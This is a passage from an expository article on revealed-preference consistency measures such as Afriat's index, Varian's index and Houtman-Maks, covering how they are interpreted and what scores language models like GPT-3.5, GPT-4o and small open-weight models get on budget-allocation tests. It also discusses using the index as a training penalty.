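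The index is never smaller than 1 minus the Afriat index, which is 0.2 here. With two goods it is easy to compute, because it equals the largest ε over all pairs of observations. It also works for budgets that aren't straight lines. For example, a progressive income tax puts kinks in the budget line between leisure and consumption. Shrinking that budget by scaling it down gives different results from shrinking it by taking away hours, but the slope of the budget line at the chosen point is usually clear.

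*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2018) uses the same idea to measure how far choices about risk are from expected utility, the theory that people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. Its measure, e, is the smallest number that lets expected utility explain the choices when a person's beliefs about the odds between any two outcomes can be wrong by a factor of up to 1 + e. Assuming misperceived prices or random shocks to utility instead of wrong beliefs gives the same e. De Clippel and Rozen's index for expected utility with risk aversion is equivalent but on a different scale, with ε = e/(1 + e).

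A model can have a perfect Afriat index and still be far from expected utility. In the task where a language model divides 100 points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that pays, the model might always put everything into asset B. Its choices would satisfy GARP, because they maximise the amount of B. But when a dollar from A costs 1.25 points and a dollar from B costs 5, the model gets a 50% chance of 20 dollars when it could have had a 50% chance of 80. Risk-averse expected utility can explain this only if the model treats B as at least four times as likely to pay as A, so e is at least 3 and ε at least 0.75. Shrinking the budgets doesn't help, because the problem is how the model responds to the slope of the budget line.

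Echenique, Imai and Saito found the same gap in people. In three experiments with more than 1,000 participants each, many had an Afriat index close to 1 but made choices that were far from consistent with expected utility.

### Two systems in opposite order

Suppose two systems each answer 25 budget questions and spend the same amount every time. System A contradicts itself once, in a two-observation cycle with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8. System B has twelve two-observation cycles, each with both ratios equal to 0.9. No observation belongs to more than one cycle, and neither system has any other contradictions.

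| Measure | System A | System B | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat index | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
| Varian's mean efficiency | 0.992 | 0.952 | A |
| Houtman-Maks index | 24/25 | 13/25 | A |
| Minimum cost index (lower is better) | 0.008 | 0.048 | A |
| Money pump, worst cycle (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.10 | B |

System A needs one loss of 0.2, so its mean efficiency is 1 − 0.2/25 = 0.992. System B needs twelve losses of 0.1, so its mean efficiency is 1 − 1.2/25 = 0.952. We have to remove one observation from A's data and twelve from B's for each to satisfy GARP.

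The measures disagree because they combine contradictions differently. In Cherchye and colleagues' family of rules, A's loss is 0.2^ρ and B's is 12 × 0.1^ρ before taking the root. These are equal when 2^ρ = 12, or ρ ≈ 3.6, so A is more consistent below that value and B is more consistent above it. The theory of utility maximisation doesn't determine ρ. The choice depends on whether one large mistake is worse than a dozen small ones, which depends on how the system is used. For an AI agent that moves large sums in single transactions, the worst case may matter more, while for one that makes thousands of small purchases, the mean is closer to what its owner would lose.

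de Clippel and Rozen acknowledge that some people would call a buyer with rare, serious lapses more rational than one with frequent, moderate ones. They think that economists mostly use the worst case because the alternatives are hard to compute. That was a better reason in 1990 than it is now, at least for datasets of 25 or 50 observations.

Mean efficiency also has a weakness, which is that consistent answers to extra questions can raise it. If both systems answered another 225 questions without a further contradiction, A's mean efficiency would rise to 0.9992 and B's to 0.9952, while their Afriat indices would stay the same. In a long questionnaire, a serious contradiction can therefore barely lower mean efficiency, so mean efficiencies are comparable only between systems that faced the same budgets.

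Reversals also occur in real data. De Clippel and Rozen computed their index for the 1,182 Dutch adults who each chose from 25 budgets. For about 15% of all pairs of participants, it reversed the Afriat index's ranking of who was more rational. Both indices are worst-case measures, so these reversals come from what they measure in each observation, not from how they combine the results.

### Continuous or accurate, but not both

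A measure is continuous if a tiny change in the data never makes the score jump, and accurate if only data that satisfy GARP get a perfect score. Because of ties, no measure can be both, and Chen, Lanier and Quah work out which property each measure lacks.

The Afriat index and Varian's index are continuous but not accurate. So is the swaps index, which measures how much of the budget the buyer would have preferred to her choice. The Houtman-Maks index and the money pump are accurate but not continuous. In the earlier example of a tie, with the bundles (4, 4) and (2, 5), the Afriat index and the mean efficiency are both 1, the Houtman-Maks index is 1/2, and the money pump is 3 out of total spending of 24, or 0.125. If the first bundle changes to (3.99, 4.02), GARP holds. The Afriat index and the mean efficiency stay at 1, but the Houtman-Maks index jumps from 1/2 to 1 and the money pump drops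 from 0.125 to 0.

Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that Varian's index and the swaps index, like the Afriat index, fail only when every contradictory cycle includes a tie. In such cases the Houtman-Maks index can still distinguish one contradiction from twenty.

Chen, Lanier and Quah see no principled way to choose between the two properties. They warn that the choice can change a study's results if many of its datasets lie close to the boundary between passing and failing. A language model that gives round answers may well produce such datasets. The practical solution is to report one measure of each kind. The Afriat index and the Houtman-Maks index make a good pair, because the first reflects the size of the worst contradiction and the second the number of observations one would have to drop.

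The choice of index also matters for inferring a system's preferences from inconsistent data. The Houtman-Maks index always has a best-fitting utility function, one that rationalises the largest consistent set of observations, but the Afriat and Varian indices may not have one. In the example with the tie, every continuous and increasing utility function implies some waste, but another always implies less. Chen, Lanier and Quah therefore accept a conclusion about preferences only if it holds for every utility function that fits at least as well as some benchmark. They used this method to estimate how much more of other drinks American households would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda. The Afriat, Varian and Houtman-Maks indices gave broadly similar answers, and Varian's index consistently gave the narrowest range.

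## What a value means and whether it can rank systems

Economists commonly take an Afriat index of 0.8 to mean that the buyer wasted 20% of her income. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, apply this reading to their experiment with the 1,182 Dutch adults. The average index was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. They write that older people "waste" a larger share of their earnings than young people, by up to 5.1 percentage points. The gap is up to 3.3 points between people with low and high incomes, 2.6 between those with less and more education, and 2.4 between women and men. *Ever since Ellsberg* more carefully says that the buyer leaves "up to" 20% of the budget on the table.

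### Wasted by what standard?

Echenique objects that money is wasted only if it could have served some goal better, and the obvious goal is the buyer's own utility. When the index is below 1, no utility function fits her choices, so we have no standard for deciding which of her purchases were mistakes.

Even without a standard, we can calculate how much she could have saved, but the amount depends on what we imagine her doing instead. In Echenique's two observations, she spent 1 each time, or 2 in total. At the second prices she paid 1 for (1, 0), although (0.4, 0.8), which she had preferred at the first prices, cost only 0.8. If that purchase was the mistake, she could have spent 1.8 in total, a saving of 10%. But she could also have bought each bundle at the other prices, as the trader does in the money pump, and owned the same goods for 1.3, a saving of 35%. Neither saving matches the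 20% suggested by Afriat's index, which is 0.8 here.

### A bound on cost efficiency

Polisson and Quah reply that they see no difficulty in interpreting the index. Their reading doesn't require us to know the buyer's utility function, because it covers all continuous and increasing ones. If the index is 0.8, two things are true for any small positive number ε:

- For every such utility function, there is at least one observation in which the buyer could have reached the utility of her chosen bundle and saved more than 20% − ε of her spending.
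- For some such utility function, there is no observation in which she could have saved more than 20% + ε.

In Echenique's data, every utility function implies that the buyer could have saved at least 20% on one of her purchases without being worse off. If the function ranks (0.4, 0.8) at least as high as (1, 0), she could have bought (0.4, 0.8) at the second prices for 0.8, saving 20%. If it ranks (1, 0) higher, she could have bought (1, 0) at the first prices for 0.5, saving 50%.

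The most favourable functions rank (0.4, 0.8) just above (1, 0). A bundle slightly smaller than (0.4, 0.8) could then still replace (1, 0), so the possible saving is slightly more than 20%, which is why the statement needs an ε. Solving the Afriat inequalities gives functions of this kind. The earlier solution at e = 0.75 gives a function under which neither purchase could have been more than 25% cheaper, and a solution at e = 0.79 would lower that limit to 21%.

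In a laboratory experiment, the bound means that, whatever the participant's utility function, the experimenter could have cut her budget by almost 20% in at least one round and still left her able to do as well as she did.

The 20% is her largest loss on any single observation, judged by the utility function that makes this largest loss as small as possible. It is not an average over observations or a share of total income. Under her true preferences, her largest loss could be much more than 20%, but not noticeably less.

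Polisson and Quah also respond to the 35% figure. Suppose a buyer chooses (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). She spends 2 and then 8. These choices satisfy GARP, yet she could have swapped the bundles and paid 4 each time, saving 20% of the total. This isn't irrational, since the second purchase might be food for a festival, when she wants more despite the higher prices. So the fact that a buyer could save money by moving purchases between dates doesn't prove that her choices are inconsistent. Participants in the Dutch experiment could not have saved this way, because Choi and colleagues paid each of them for one randomly selected round.

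This reading avoids the main problem with the idea of waste, but it assumes that a single utility function is the right standard for all the purchases. If her tastes changed between purchases, each purchase could have been the best available according to her tastes at the time, and she would have wasted nothing as judged by those tastes.

### Failing to tell bundles apart

Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, interprets the index in terms of limited perception rather than waste. People can tell two temperatures or tastes apart only if one is stronger than the other by a certain ratio, and Dziewulski assumes that buyers compare bundles with similarly limited precision. The buyer has a stable utility function, but she notices that one bundle is better than another only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold.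 She may therefore pick any affordable bundle that isn't noticeably worse than the alternatives.

Suppose a consumer always notices that one bundle is better than another when it contains at least λ times as much of every good. Dziewulski proves that the Afriat index equals 1/λ*, where λ* is the smallest λ that can explain her choices (strictly, the lower limit of the values that can). An index of 0.8 means that λ* is 1.25, so a bundle must contain 25% more of every good before she is sure to notice that it is better.

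For the Dutch adults, the median λ* was 1.075 and the mean 1.18. Estimates for the senses range from 1.017 for temperature to 1.25 for bitter substances. Dziewulski treats the comparison with the senses cautiously, and the evidence for it is mixed. Older participants had higher thresholds, which matches the decline of taste and smell with age, but women also had higher thresholds than men, although studies of taste and smell find no overall difference between the sexes.

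He also let the threshold vary from round to round and looked for the lowest possible average. The mean across participants fell from 1.18 to 1.021. In budget terms, the average loss per round was at most about 2%, compared with the 12% that the Afriat index implies. Since only one random round counted for payment, the smaller figure is a better guide to how much the participants lost through inconsistency, if we judge them by the utility functions that fit them best.

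The proof shows that the two models fit exactly the same data up to ties, so choices from budgets can't show whether a buyer wasted money or overlooked a difference. But a tester could check directly whether a language model overlooks differences by offering it a bundle next to one with 10% more of everything. A current language model would probably choose the larger bundle every time. If so, an index of 0.8 would need another explanation, such as changing preferences or errors in working out what is affordable.

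Dziewulski called the waste reading appealing in the 2018 version of the paper, but described the index as ad hoc and lacking an appealing economic interpretation in the published article of the same title (Dziewulski, 2020).

### Alice and Bob

The index could rank systems even without a full interpretation of its values, as long as the system with the higher index were always the more consistent one. Echenique tests this with two buyers, Alice and Bob, who switch between two tastes. With the first taste, they spend 10% of their income on good 1 and 90% on good 2, and with the second they do the reverse. Spending fixed shares like these maximises a Cobb-Douglas utility function, which is a simple type, so every purchase is the best one for the buyer's taste at the time. Both buyers have an Afriat index of 0.8, although Alice has the second taste in one period out of ten and Bob has it in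 every second period.

This result occurs, for example, when income is 20 and prices alternate between (2, 2) and (3, 1) over ten periods. At (2, 2), Alice and Bob both have the first taste and buy (1, 9). At (3, 1), Bob has the second taste and buys (6, 2). Alice buys (6, 2) in only one of these five periods and keeps her usual shares in the other four.

The bundle (6, 2) would have cost 16 at prices (2, 2), or 80% of income, and (1, 9) would have cost 12 at prices (3, 1), or 60%. The index is the larger of these ratios, 0.8. Alice's single lapse is enough to create this cycle. Bob's other four lapses only repeat it, so his index is also 0.8.

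Some other measures do separate Alice and Bob. Varian's mean loss is 0.04 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The Houtman-Maks index is 9/10 for Alice, since dropping one observation makes her choices consistent, and 5/10 for Bob.

The index also depends on when the exception occurs. If Alice's one exception had come at prices (2, 2), she would have bought (9, 1). That bundle costs 28 at the other prices, more than her income, so her choices would have satisfied GARP and her index would have been 1, even though her tastes had changed just as often and by just as much.

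### Less stable preferences, higher index

Alice and Bob at least tie. In Echenique's second example, which has four goods, the buyer with the less stable preferences gets the higher index. He measures instability by the distance between the two lists of expenditure shares that a buyer switches between. If these are α and β, the distance is

d = √( Σᵢ (αᵢ − βᵢ)² ).

An example with two buyers, Carol and Dave, shows how the reversal happens. Both have an income of 100 and face prices (1, 2, 4, 5) and then (2, 1, 5, 4). Carol buys only the first two goods, and Dave buys only the last two.

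| Buyer | Spending at the first prices | Spending at the second prices | Distance | Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 20 on good 1, 80 on good 2 | 80 on good 1, 20 on good 2 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Dave | 10 on good 3, 90 on good 4 | 90 on good 3, 10 on good 4 | 1.13 | 0.845 |

Carol buys 20 and 40 units of her two goods, then 40 and 20. Each bundle would have cost 80 at the prices she faced when she bought the other. Dave buys 2.5 and 18 units of his two goods, then 18 and 2.5, and each bundle would have cost 84.5 at the other's prices. Dave's tastes change more than Carol's, but his index is higher because his goods' prices are closer together. They never differ by more than 25%, while one of Carol's goods always costs twice as much as the other. If Dave had split his spending between Carol's goods in the same proportions, his index would have been 0.65.

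Echenique points out that Varian's index and the money pump are open to the same criticism. With these numbers, Varian's mean loss is 0.1 for Carol and 0.0775 for Dave, and the money pump is 0.2 for Carol and 0.155 for Dave, so both measures also rank Dave as more consistent. All of these measures are based on money, and a change of taste costs little when the goods have similar prices. The Houtman-Maks index is 1/2 for both people, so it doesn't rank them.

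Whether this is a defect depends on what we want to know. The index ranks Dave and Carol correctly by cost, because Dave's changes of mind are cheaper at these prices, but wrongly by how far their preferences move, which is closer to what people usually mean by incoherence. An AI system with unstable preferences could get a high index because the test offered it goods at similar prices, and then lose much more when prices moved further apart.

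### Equal steps in the index

Comparing the sizes of differences is harder still. Suppose a buyer always spends the same share of her income on whichever of two goods is more expensive, and vary that share:

| Share spent on the more expensive good | Distance | Index with goods 1 and 2 | Index with goods 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.935 |
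| 80% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.845 |
| 100% | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Each row adds the same amount of instability. With goods 1 and 2, the first step doesn't change the index, the second lowers it by 0.05 and each later step lowers it by 0.15. With goods 3 and 4, most steps lower it by 0.045. The index is lower with goods 3 and 4 at 60% and 70%, but lower with goods 1 and 2 from 80%, so the effect of the prices also changes direction.

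This matters for regressions, which usually treat a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 as equal to a rise from 0.95 to 1. A training method that made every system more stable by the same amount could seem to help some systems a lot and others not at all. Dziewulski's thresholds have a similar problem, because λ* is the reciprocal of the index. Raising the index from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers λ* by 0.33, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers λ* by only 0.11. For the Dutch adults, the mean of λ* is 1.18, while the reciprocal of the mean index is about 1.135.

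Equal steps in the index have the same meaning if we read it as a bound on cost, since each step is the same share of a budget. But the choice of unit can still affect the result. *Measuring Rationality* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2019) found that correlations between inconsistency and personal characteristics can change sign when inconsistency is measured in dollars instead of percentages. This is likely because people with larger budgets lose more dollars for the same percentage. The problem is smaller in experimental data, where budgets tend to be similar in size.

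### Which uses hold up

The bound on cost efficiency holds despite Echenique's criticism. Suppose an AI agent that spends its owner's money has an index of 0.8. Then, whatever fixed objective the owner has, provided that more is better, the agent could have met it equally well on at least one purchase while spending about 20% less. The owner can use this bound without knowing the agent's objective or believing that it has one.

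The index can still rank systems in a narrower sense. If two systems answer the same budget questions, the one with the higher index has the smaller worst loss when we judge each by the utility function that suits it best. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) goes further. It compares four language models and treats higher scores as "greater economic rationality". But the case of Alice and Bob shows that a score can fail to reflect how often a system departs from its usual preferences, and the case of Carol and Dave shows the same for the size of those departures.

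Such reversals may matter less in studies of large groups. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) uses the Afriat index to measure decision-making ability and notes that other indices correlate closely with it. Choi and colleagues reached similar conclusions with every index they tried. But indices that correlate closely across a thousand people can still rank two particular systems differently, and comparisons of language models often involve only a handful. Echenique advises reporting several indices.

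A ranking from one task may also not hold on another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the supermarket purchases of 1,055 shoppers over 24 months with the same people's choices in 22 rounds of a risk experiment. Consistency scores from the two settings were uncorrelated on every index used. Another 302 shoppers did experimental tasks about risk, giving and food, and their scores were moderately correlated across those tasks. Supermarket choices were also more random than experimental ones, and they varied with season, time of day and discounts. If language models are similar, a model's score on simple budget questions may be a poor predictor of how consistently it shops.

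The index can be a useful predictor in regressions even if its meaning is disputed. Choi and colleagues found that an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after accounting for income, education and other characteristics. This association doesn't depend on interpreting the index as a measure of waste, but their statement that older people waste 5.1 percentage points more of their earnings does. That statement also treats a bound on each person's worst round as if it applied to every round.

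Comparisons within a single dataset are safer, because the budgets and choices stay the same. *Ever since Ellsberg* compares how well different theories of choice under uncertainty fit the choices of each of 154 people. The score was 0.038 higher on average under the better of two more flexible theories for each person than under expected utility. This difference is how much less the budgets have to shrink under the more flexible theory, although it is still not a share of the person's total spending.

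Andrews accepts that Echenique's concerns about interpretation are inherent to the index, but still proposes 1 minus the index as a training penalty. A penalty only has to fall as choices improve, so it doesn't require an agreed unit of irrationality. But training on a fixed range of prices would do little to correct preference changes that barely lower the index at those prices. Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new choice problems based on the first model's earlier performance. It could search for the prices at which unstable preferences lower the index most.

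## Values measured for language models

Language models have scored close to 1 on budget questions in a familiar format, higher than most people do. Their scores can fall to the level of random answers when the wording or layout changes, even if the budgets stay the same. A model can also score high by following a very simple rule.

### GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo their 25 questions 100 times in each of the four versions, at a temperature of 0, and collected 10,000 answers. They also recruited 347 people from a representative American sample and randomly assigned each to the original format or one of two altered formats.

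| Version | People, original format | GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5 runs that satisfied GARP | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 95 of 100 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 89 of 100 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Payment to a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 81 of 100 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 92 of 100 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

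In the original format, the model's average index was between 0.012 and 0.036 higher than people's. Chen and colleagues also simulated buyers who pick a random point on each budget line. Their figures imply an average index of about 0.72 for these buyers. This makes 0.72 a more useful baseline than 0 for judging the scores in the table.

Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 left the average index about the same but produced more invalid replies (4.7% at 0.5 and 9.8% at 1), which the researchers excluded.

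### The same budgets in different words

The original questions stated how many dollars one point would return, for example 0.8. The reversed wording stated how many points were needed for one dollar, in this case 1.25. Both describe the same budget, but the index fell in all four versions with the reversed wording. With payments to a stranger, it averaged 0.698, slightly worse than random answers, and 88 of the 100 runs scored below 0.9.

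A system can score lower than random choices would if it responds to prices in the wrong direction. In the original format, GPT-3.5 bought less of whatever became more expensive. The rank correlation between relative quantities and relative prices was −0.951 for payments to a stranger. With the reversed wording it was 0.267, so the model tended to buy more of whatever became more expensive, like the buyer in Echenique's example.

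In the other altered format, the model picked one of 11 points on the budget line. It chose the two ends of the line much more often than before, and its average index fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's consistency also fell in both altered formats, but by less.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model relied on phrases common in its training text. "50-50 split" often appears in discussions of dividing things, and "all or nothing" in discussions of options. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model that always split its points evenly would satisfy GARP, and so would one that always took the first option. The index falls only if the model switches between rules or misapplies them.

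### Four later models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* repeated two of the versions, risk and payment to a stranger, with four models from 2024 and early 2025: two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model ran at its default temperature, between 0.3 and 1, and answered the 25 questions 100 times in each condition. In the baseline, the researchers asked one question at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

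| Model | Risk: baseline | Risk: one prompt | Risk: 21 options | Stranger: baseline | Stranger: one prompt | Stranger: 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

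The two large models scored at least 0.994 in every condition. The small models did much worse when all 25 questions came in a single prompt, and two of their averages fell close to 0.72, the score of Chen and colleagues' random buyers. The researchers suggest that a single prompt gives a model less chance to reason through each question.

The small models' scores also fell when they chose from a list of 21 options, spaced 5 points apart, instead of allocating freely. The large models' results show that spacing this coarse barely lowers a consistent chooser's score, so the drop comes from how the small models handle lists.

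Qwen's choices also became less consistent as the numbers grew. When the researchers multiplied all returns by 10, 100 and 1,000, its average index for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. Greater caution at higher stakes would be reasonable, but it doesn't explain the contradictions between rounds, because every round within a condition had the same scale.

Temperature again made no significant difference for any of the four models, at settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers also gave the models personas, such as an elderly person, an Asian decision maker or a mathematician, and none of the 112 comparisons with the baseline was significant.

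The same kinds of persona often changed what the models chose in games about sharing money and taking risks, where 35.7% of the comparisons were significant. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) similarly found that asking models to act as students generally lowered what they would pay for hotel-room features. A persona can evidently change a model's preferences without making them less consistent.

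### Expert roles

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a far larger effect. Wen used system messages to give OpenAI's o1-mini different roles and ran each role 100 times, with 25 rounds per run. The average index was 0.916 for a basic agent, 0.298 for an economist and 0.127 for a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialisation conflicts with economic rationality. Andrews cites the result as evidence that roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP.

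These numbers may be wrong. In a table, Wen lists an average index of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 and attributes it to Chen and colleagues, but their own averages in the original format are all at least 0.997. The table also lists only 3 GARP violations for GPT-3.5. If that means 3 of the 100 runs violated GARP, the other 97 must have scored 1, and the average can't be below 0.97.

The experts' scores are also implausibly low. Wen says the budget task is consistent with that of Chen and colleagues, in which each point returned 0.1 to 1 dollar. With those returns, an index of 0.127 or less requires one round in which a point in A returns at most 0.127 dollars and another in which a point in B returns at most that much. Fewer than one in five random sets of 25 rounds contain both, so even the worst possible answers would average more than 0.127. Wen may have used a wider range of returns, or the calculation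 may contain an error. Unless someone reproduces the scores, they are weak evidence that expert roles make a model less consistent.

### Models released in 2026

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from tasks other than dividing a budget. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, for example, models choose between two portfolios.

A LessWrong post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In separate sessions, the models chose between two gambles and put a price on each. They often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. The models' choices and prices often conflicted even at the highest reasoning settings.

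A budget experiment that uses only one format can't detect this kind of inconsistency, because it never compares a choice with a price. The 2026 models might score near 1 on the standard 25 questions and still give inconsistent answers across formats.

More reasoning seems to help on some tests. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but substantially better compliance in models that generate more reasoning text before answering.

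### Simple rules that score 1

When two models both average 1.000, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 do on the risk questions, the index can't rank them. It also can't show how they reached their answers, because many simple rules satisfy GARP at all prices. Suppose a point in A returns 0.8 dollars and a point in B returns 0.2:

| Rule | Points in A and B | Amounts bought | Utility function that the rule maximises |
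|---|---|---|---|
| Split the points evenly | 50 and 50 | 40 and 10 | a × b |
| Put everything on the higher return | 100 and 0 | 80 and 0 | a + b |
| Buy equal amounts | 20 and 80 | 16 and 16 | the smaller of a and b |
| Divide the points in proportion to the returns | 80 and 20 | 64 and 4 | √a + √b |

GPT-3.5's answers closely match a rule of dividing the points in proportion to the returns. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function of the form αa^ρ + (1 − α)b^ρ, or an equivalent one, to the answers in each version, where α is the weight on one of the goods and ρ determines how strongly purchases respond to prices. For GPT-3.5, α was between 0.501 and 0.512 and ρ between 0.466 and 0.520 in all four versions. The estimates for people varied much more, from 0.513 to 0.735 for α and from 0.330 to 0.981 for ρ.

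If α and ρ are both exactly 0.5, the best allocation follows the proportional rule. Let M and N be the returns on A and B, and m the points in A. The buyer maximises

√(Mm) + √(N(100 − m)),

and setting the derivative to zero gives m/(100 − m) = M/N. With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, that means 80 points in A and 20 in B. GPT-3.5 gave exactly this answer to a practice question, with 80 points for itself and 20 for the stranger.

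The model may therefore have turned the numbers in the prompt directly into an allocation, whether the goods were assets, dates, people or food. This would explain why it seemed to have nearly the same preferences over money for a stranger as over tomatoes. Afriat's theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits the answers, so the model needn't have cared about either good.

Chen and colleagues worried that the answers might cluster in one part of the budget line, so they checked whether the model bought less of a good when its price rose. It did, with average rank correlations between −0.951 and −0.992. But splitting the points evenly between the two goods would give an even stronger correlation of −1, because spending the same amount on both makes relative quantities the exact inverse of relative prices.

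The instructions can also suggest a decision rule. In the baseline for risk, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* told the models to find solutions that "maximize your payoff". A model that interprets this as maximizing the average payoff will put everything on the option with the higher return and score 1. Telling GPT-4o instead to pick the solutions it liked most, and removing the payment rule, lowered its average index by only 0.004, so the wording doesn't fully account for its high score.

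A harder test might separate the best models. Andrews notes that the 2023 experiment had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that researchers can collect far more answers from language models than from people. But adding goods alone would not make the test harder. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of budgets, the probability that random spending violates GARP falls exponentially as the number of goods grows.

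This happens because random spending over many goods is usually fairly even. Suppose two budgets have the same income and each bundle splits spending equally across all goods. Each bundle's cost at the other budget's prices, as a share of income, is then an average of price ratios. The ratios in one direction are the reciprocals of those in the other, so the two averages can't both be below 1. At least one bundle is therefore unaffordable at the other budget's prices, unless both cost exactly the income. A contradiction requires spending to be concentrated on goods that are relatively cheap in the other budget. A harder test therefore needs more budgets as well as more goods.

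### One score for each conversation

In the baseline of *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a model could see its earlier answers and imitate them. When all 25 questions were in one prompt, it could also see later prices before answering the first question. In both formats the choices can depend on one another, so Andrews's result on ties doesn't apply.

An index computed this way measures consistency within a single conversation. Suppose a model splits its points evenly throughout one conversation and puts them all on the option with the higher return throughout another. Both conversations score 1, but choices taken from the two can contradict each other. If an AI agent starts a new conversation for every purchase, its owner cares about consistency across conversations, which neither score measures.

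Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on this for GPT-3.5. They sent the 25 questions in an unbroken sequence to make the answers less variable. To check the test, they also built 10,000 artificial datasets, each with 25 choices drawn at random from different runs. For choices about risk, about 8% of these datasets violated GARP, compared with 5% of the real runs. The figures were 26% and 11% for choices between money now and money later, 26% and 19% for payments to a stranger, and about 9% and 8% for food. When they mixed different people's choices in the same way, at least 95% of the datasets violated GARP.

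At a temperature of 0, GPT-3.5 followed nearly the same rule in every run, as one might expect. At higher temperatures, some of its estimated preferences varied more from run to run, but the average index hardly changed. This may be because the model settled on a slightly different rule in each run and then followed its own earlier answers. If so, the finding that temperature doesn't affect the index may hold only for questions asked in sequence. Asking each question in a new conversation would test this.

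### The index as a training penalty

Andrews proposes using 1 minus the Afriat index as a penalty to evaluate and train language models. A developer would generate budgets, assign the model a fixed role, collect its allocations and compute the penalty. This requires no correct answers or human ratings. The developer could also describe the same budget in several ways, so the penalty covers contradictions caused by wording. For example, GPT-3.5's choices under the original and reversed prices might contradict each other.

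Andrews points out that many benchmarks check only selected signs of rationality. By Afriat's theorem, GARP is both necessary and sufficient for answers to be consistent with utility maximisation, so a model that satisfies it can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same answers. He proposes similar penalties for choices under uncertainty and for stated probabilities, the latter based on how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the model.

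Andrews doesn't report training a model with the penalty. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) took a related approach in *GARP-EFM*, where they fine-tuned a forecasting model on artificial choices that satisfy GARP. According to Andrews, this substantially improved the model's predictions of consumers' choices. But learning to predict consumers' choices is different from learning to make consistent choices of its own.

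Andrews says the penalty can't replace other training signals, since a consistent model may still have a terrible objective. He adds that the choice of axioms matters. For instance, subjective expected utility assumes that a person has a utility function and a single set of probabilities, so it rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, a preference some people consider sensible in an AI system. His penalty for choices under uncertainty covers only payoffs in money. He also acknowledges that some researchers reject rational choice theory as a foundation for the behaviour of language models.

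A model trained only on this penalty could learn to split every budget evenly. That would bring the penalty to zero at all prices, in all roles and under all descriptions of the budget, so adding paraphrases wouldn't prevent it. Models may already lean this way, since Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favour equal splits when dividing money between themselves and others, although hiding the social context shifted their choices. A user who dislikes half the groceries would be poorly served by an even split, so other training signals would have to reward the model for buying what its user wants.

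The penalty also gives little guidance on which answer to change. The index equals a single cost ratio, and if incomes are fixed, a small change to the answers can affect it only by changing one particular bundle. In Echenique's example, the ratio is the cost of the first bundle, (0.4, 0.8), at the second prices. Moving that choice along its budget line to (0.5, 0.75) raises the index from 0.8 to 0.875, while a small change to the second choice has no effect. But the second choice may be the mistake, and changing it to (0.5, 1) would remove the contradiction. In a batch of 25 answers, the penalty would usually respond to small changes in only one. Varian's mean loss could respond to changes in several, but it is harder to compute.

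Training might also teach a model to recognise budget questions and answer them with a fixed rule, while its other choices stay as inconsistent as before. Testing the model on purchases in formats not used in training would help detect this.

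## What sampling does to the index

Afriat's index describes a dataset, and a language model that samples its answers can produce a different dataset each time. What we would like to score is its stochastic policy, the rule that gives each possible answer to a budget question a probability. A policy can get at least three different numbers:

- The average index. Draw one answer for each budget, compute the index, repeat this many times and take the mean.
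- The index of a pooled dataset. Draw several answers for each budget, put them all into one dataset and compute its index once.
- The index of the average answers. Average the bundles drawn for each budget, then compute the index of these averages.

The published scores for language models are closest to the average index. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, for instance, each score is the mean over 100 runs, each with one answer per budget. But the answers in a run came from a single conversation, so they weren't independent. In the examples below, every draw comes from a new conversation.

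### A rare slip

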